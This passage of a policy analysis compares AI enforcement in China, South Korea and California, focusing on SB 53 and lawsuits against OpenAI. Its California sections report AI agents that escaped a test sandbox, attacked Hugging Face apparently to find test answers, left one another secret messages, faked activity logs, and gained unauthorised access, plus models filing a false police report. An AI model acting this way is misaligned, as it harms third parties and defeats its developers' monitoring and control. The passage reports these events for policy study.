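The absence of published penalties is weaker evidence, because China's law on administrative penalties only requires officials to publish decisions that have "a certain social impact", which leaves out minor cases. For a city that publishes half of its decisions, the chance that no penalty became public would be about 1 in 1,000 if it had punished ten companies, but 1 in 2 if it had punished only one. A lack of published penalties would therefore rule out regular enforcement, but not an occasional warning.

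The lack of public risk assessments is almost no evidence that companies haven't done them. Companies would normally keep them private or give them to officials in confidence, so a city could hold many that the public never sees. Chinese officials also often summon a company for a talk before they consider a penalty, and many of these meetings never become public. However, a duty that leaves no public trace can't do much to deter other companies, and fines on American paper mills had most of their effect by deterring other mills.

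### The national regulator's campaigns

The Cyberspace Administration of China has a much clearer enforcement record. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. In June it reported that, in the first phase, it and its local offices had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, removed more than 960,000 pieces of content and dealt with about 3,700 accounts.

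The campaign had 13 targets across its two phases, including unregistered services, "undressing" apps, missing labels, rumours, impersonation, pornography, poorly managed training data and harm to children. One covered bad advice in fields such as medicine and finance, which could kill someone. None was about a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, or about a developer losing control of a model. The regulator's totals do not separate registration cases from content cases, but none of the cases appears to have concerned catastrophic risk.

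Individual cases follow the same pattern:

- In 2024 a district cyberspace office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing site that had produced banned content, and suspended the writing function for 15 days.
- Another Chongqing district office acted against a company that offered access to ChatGPT without the required security assessment.
- In 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office opened penalty cases against several generative AI sites that had refused to correct violations.

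These sanctions were small, and most of the companies were obscure. Closing thousands of minor apps is also much easier than inspecting a leading developer. But district offices with few AI experts brought the Chongqing cases within about a year of the national measures taking effect.

The Shanghai cases are the most useful for comparison because the city's cyberspace office and its industry commission deal with many of the same AI companies, under the same city leadership. The cyberspace office opened penalty cases, while the commission helped the industry grow. The city's review for high-risk products apparently never started.

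### Did the promoters enforce less?

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission has acted against AI companies several times. In 2021 it fined the maker of the chatbot Lee Luda 103.3 million won, more than three times the maximum fine under the AI act, for misusing private conversations. In 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for failing to report a data leak promptly. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the commission's recommendation.

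| Body | Is promoting AI one of its main jobs? | Known action against AI companies | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's science ministry | Yes | Advice, with investigations and sanctions on hold except after serious harm | Mostly labels and the definition of high-impact AI |
| South Korea's privacy commission | No | Fines and a recommendation to suspend an app | Personal data |
| Industry departments in Shenzhen and Shanghai | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
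| China's cyberspace administration and its local offices | No | Warnings, suspensions and the removal of apps and content | Content, registration and personal rights |

In both countries, the bodies that promote AI have done less visible enforcement than the bodies that don't. The multitask model predicts this, but the comparison covers only two countries, and the bodies enforce different laws. At least three other explanations are worth considering.

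The newness of the rules explains the Korean ministry's enforcement record quite well, because its act is less than a year old. The privacy commission fined Lee Luda's maker only eight months after becoming an independent central agency, but it was enforcing a law from 2011. Newness can't explain the Chinese cities' record, because their regulations are older than the national measures that district offices were enforcing by 2024.

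The agencies' staffs are small. The Korean institute's 30 or so people could not supervise every company that uses AI, but they would not have to, since only a handful of developers could plausibly fall under Article 32. A shortage of staff is a good reason to examine a few companies first, but not to suspend all investigations. The work of the district offices in Chongqing suggests that an agency can enforce simple rules with little expertise, although it gives no evidence about hard ones.

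Unclear rules are the best of the rival explanations for weak enforcement. An official can check in minutes whether a service has completed the filing procedure in China's national measures, but nobody can check as easily whether AI is "high-risk" in Shenzhen or has a "significant impact" in South Korea. However, the same governments that promote AI are responsible for making these rules clear. The Chinese cities finished their subsidy rules but not their high-risk procedures, and the Korean ministry considered writing its decree to favour development. If promotion is one reason the rules stayed vague, treating vagueness as a separate cause would understate how much promotion weakens enforcement.

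The Chinese record also shows the limits of giving enforcement to a body that doesn't have to promote the industry. The cyberspace administration mainly enforces content rules, because content is what its superiors care about and can count. It has the staff, the powers and the willingness to shut services down, but it has no visible record of acting on catastrophic risk, because the national rules barely mention that risk. South Korea's law does include a frontier safety duty, but the ministry believed, at least in January, that the duty covered no existing model.

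## Enforcement so far in California

SB 53's duties took effect on 1 January 2026, without a grace period like South Korea's. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out in July without anyone telling them to. The caption of the complaint cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

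### What SB 53 produced in its first year

The largest developers publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but they mostly did so before SB 53 required it. The legislature noted this in its findings, which Cal OES, the state emergency office, repeats on its page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 mainly adds a possible penalty for companies that ignore their own frameworks.

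The emergency office also runs a confidential portal for incident reports and for large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. The public can't find out how many incident reports have arrived. CalMatters (2025) explained that the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and even the copies for legislators and the governor may leave out what a company calls a trade secret. The office's first annual totals are due in 2027.

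Legislators seem to know little more. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that analysed the bill. At a hearing on 10 August she said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The Future of Life Institute, an independent nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The companies may have done this to limit their legal risk under SB 53, but competition between them could explain the changes just as well.

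### The February complaint about OpenAI's framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The watchdog group the Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both the accusation and OpenAI's response.

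OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability in tests. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

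OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model. A court would have to decide whether that explanation changed what the framework required or only clarified it. If it changed the requirements, SB 53 would have obliged OpenAI to publish a revised framework and justify the change within 30 days.

The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No SB 53 penalty over the model appears to have become public by early December.

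In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, claiming that the company had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This dispute should be easier to settle than the one in February because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. An official would still have to decide whether OpenAI's promise covered those releases and whether some other document fulfilled it.

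### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents built on the models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

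Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. The state says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. It also had them agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

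OpenAI's own investigation found that training may have encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, models received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The incident also suggests that the February dispute was about more than paperwork. It involved different, later models, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards. But the disputed safeguards were meant for a model with strong hacking skills that slipped out of its developer's control, and OpenAI faced that problem within six months.

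### Was OpenAI required to report it?

SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of the four parts of its definition of a critical safety incident. The table applies each part to the attack.

| Part of the definition | What happened in July | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft or modification of, a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury | No |
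| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Damage nowhere near $1 billion, and no known deaths or injuries | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt | No |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs and escaped during a hacking test | Disputed |

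Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, analyzed the deception part soon after the attack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought each condition in that part was arguable and doubted that the incident met all of them.

In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence of faked logs came out later, which makes the deception condition much easier to meet.

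SB 53's exception for tests covers only a test designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, so an unplanned attack on a real company probably falls outside the exception. KQED describes the exception more broadly, as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

**Increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena considered the attack too far removed from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control. The agents did both, so only the question of scale remains. A prosecutor could also cite Fortune's (2026) report that, less than a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached a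 critical safety threshold because it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI could answer that this judgement concerned a different model and that the July attack did little lasting damage.

The state's emergency office agreed with OpenAI on this point. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A court could disagree, but the Attorney General would have to seek a penalty for a missing report that another state office had said was unnecessary.

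If a report was due, the deadline was 5 August at the latest, since OpenAI knew about the attack by 21 July and had 15 days to report it. The maximum penalty for missing the deadline would be $1 million.

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Section 22757.13, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. OpenAI's public announcement already covered most of this.

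The duty to follow a published framework may have offered the state a better case. Days after OpenAI's announcement, several experts argued that the models met the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, "critical". Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI about this and did not get a direct answer. If the framework required stronger safeguards at that level and OpenAI continued without them, the company broke SB 53 whether or not the attack was reportable.

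Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible because SB 1047's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and did not require deception. It did require a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could still have argued that the incident was too small to qualify.

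### From the investigation to the lawsuit

On 4 August, soon after the attack became public, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI, saying it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation the same month. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

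The lawsuit followed less than four months after OpenAI's announcement. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes three main claims:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment with too little monitoring, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.
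- It told users and the public that its testing was secure and closely monitored, which was misleading.
- It obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications.

The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Agents also allegedly gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems in one attack, and accessed foreign government databases containing health information.

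The figure of 80 is striking because it comes from OpenAI, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control. It could count an agent that briefly visits a forbidden website the same as one that attacks another company. The state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, so the state may not know how many were serious.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General's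 office.

The first part of this answer is largely true, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did. But similar incidents at other companies are a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The independent report is also less reassuring than it sounds because of what OpenAI excluded from its scope.

### Why the state relied on older laws

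California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Eight months before SB 53 became law, Attorney General Bonta's office argued in *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* that legislators wrote the unfair competition law broadly enough to cover new kinds of misconduct. Public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to stop conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community.

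SB 53 could still play a role in the case despite the caption. A practice is "unlawful" under the unfair competition law if it breaks almost any other law, so the state can use an SB 53 violation to support its case without suing under SB 53. The complaint's introduction does not name SB 53, but it alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a framework. Another allegation, about misleading safety claims, resembles a breach of SB 53's ban on false statements.

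Under the older laws, the state does not have to prove that the attack increased catastrophic risk, or ask a court to overrule the emergency office's view of the reporting threshold. It can also ask for much more than SB 53's civil penalties. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The possible penalties depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If all 80 losses of control were reportable under SB 53 and OpenAI reported none of them, the maximum penalty would be $80 million, or about three days of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year. Under the unfair competition law the maximum is $2,500 per violation, so the same 80 events would bring at most $200,000. But if a court counted each Californian who relied on a misleading safety claim as a separate violation, 100,000 people would bring the maximum to $250 million.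 In 2022 a California appeal court did uphold penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

The nuisance claim is less predictable. California courts held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, but in 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that it has fixed the faults behind the July attack and that a court should not supervise its research. The state will presumably cite the later incidents as evidence that the danger continues.

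These laws are limited as a way to prevent catastrophe because prosecutors can use them only when they know something has gone wrong. In July they knew because Hugging Face noticed the attack and both companies talked about it. The state might never have learned of a model that escaped and left no victim to complain. SB 53's reporting duty should cover that gap, but it mostly applies after someone has been hurt.

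### The advocacy groups' lawsuit

Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court, also under the unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the consumer group Public Citizen among the plaintiffs. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development of frontier AI. The state, by contrast, wants one company to develop it more safely.

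Much of the groups' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing such harm and no reliable way to control their systems.

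The lawsuit faces obstacles that the state's lawsuit does not. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. An organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it spent its own resources responding to the practice, and these groups may try to do so. Judges can also decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy, such as whether to halt an industry. A warning that a technology might be dangerous is also not an admission that present conduct is illegal.

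Even if the case fails, it could weaken SB 53, which depends on companies assessing and describing their own risks honestly. If plaintiffs can use a company's frank statements about risk against it, its lawyers will advise it to say less.

### Does the separate enforcer explain the action?

California gave enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General and the planning of CalCompute to another agency. The OpenAI lawsuit is fairly weak evidence that this separation works.

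The Midas Project made its first accusation in February. Nine months later there was still no visible result, though the Attorney General's office may have investigated privately. The July attack led to a formal investigation within weeks. The Attorney General was equally separate from CalCompute in both cases, so that separation cannot explain why the state responded so differently. The obvious difference is that the July attack had a victim and received national news coverage.

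Prosecutors in other states also acted without any such arrangement. Alabama has no law like SB 53, but its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, before Bonta's subpoena in September. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT. General consumer law and a public incident seem to be enough to start a case.

The Attorney General's independence may still have mattered. California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so Newsom can't dismiss Bonta for suing a company that the governor wants to keep in the state. In the multitask model, an elected prosecutor gets credit for visible cases and almost none for the number of AI companies that open offices. Bonta's office also already knew OpenAI from negotiating the terms of the company's 2025 restructuring as a for-profit.

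An agency that ran CalCompute might have been more reluctant to sue, but California's experience cannot show whether that is true. The emergency office has no role in promoting AI either, yet it read the reporting threshold narrowly. It is part of the governor's administration, which may have wanted to defend the compromise Newsom signed, but the office may also have thought the text required a narrow reading.

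In its complaint, the state calls California a global technology hub and says that AI can deliver economic growth and scientific breakthroughs only if companies develop it safely. An agency charged with both promoting AI and regulating its safety could have made the same argument.

### Proposals for strengthening SB 53

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

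This definition would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but definitions based on a past accident tend to miss later ones, and this one would miss several incidents in the two November complaints. An Anthropic model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, which required no break-in. Another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, which are unlikely to be confidential. The agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems did not attack a third party, although OpenAI separately asks for stronger protection of developers' internal systems.

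Arnold and Llerena would require reports on events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security, even if nobody gets hurt. They would also let an agency update the list of reportable events and investigate serious ones. To limit the reporting burden, companies could report many events periodically instead of within days.

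Companies may assess risks less often if they must report only when they do an assessment. SB 53 has a version of this problem, because a large developer that assesses the risks of internal use less often has fewer summaries to send the state. A minimum standard for the assessments would remove much of the incentive to avoid them.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a guide to implementing SB 53 on 10 November. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the law as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and on government bodies to verify the companies' claims. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. They want California to settle several questions early, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

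Singer and colleagues' description fits what SB 53 aims to do better than what happened in its first year. The law does not require outside audits, the investigators who examined the July attack did so on OpenAI's terms, and the Attorney General complains that even subpoenas produced little. California mostly trusted developers and had few means to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say the state must strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve much faster than officials can respond.

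Whether the state can do this depends partly on whom it can hire. One of the report's writers has since joined the emergency office that receives the incident reports. Another went to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers went to OpenAI.
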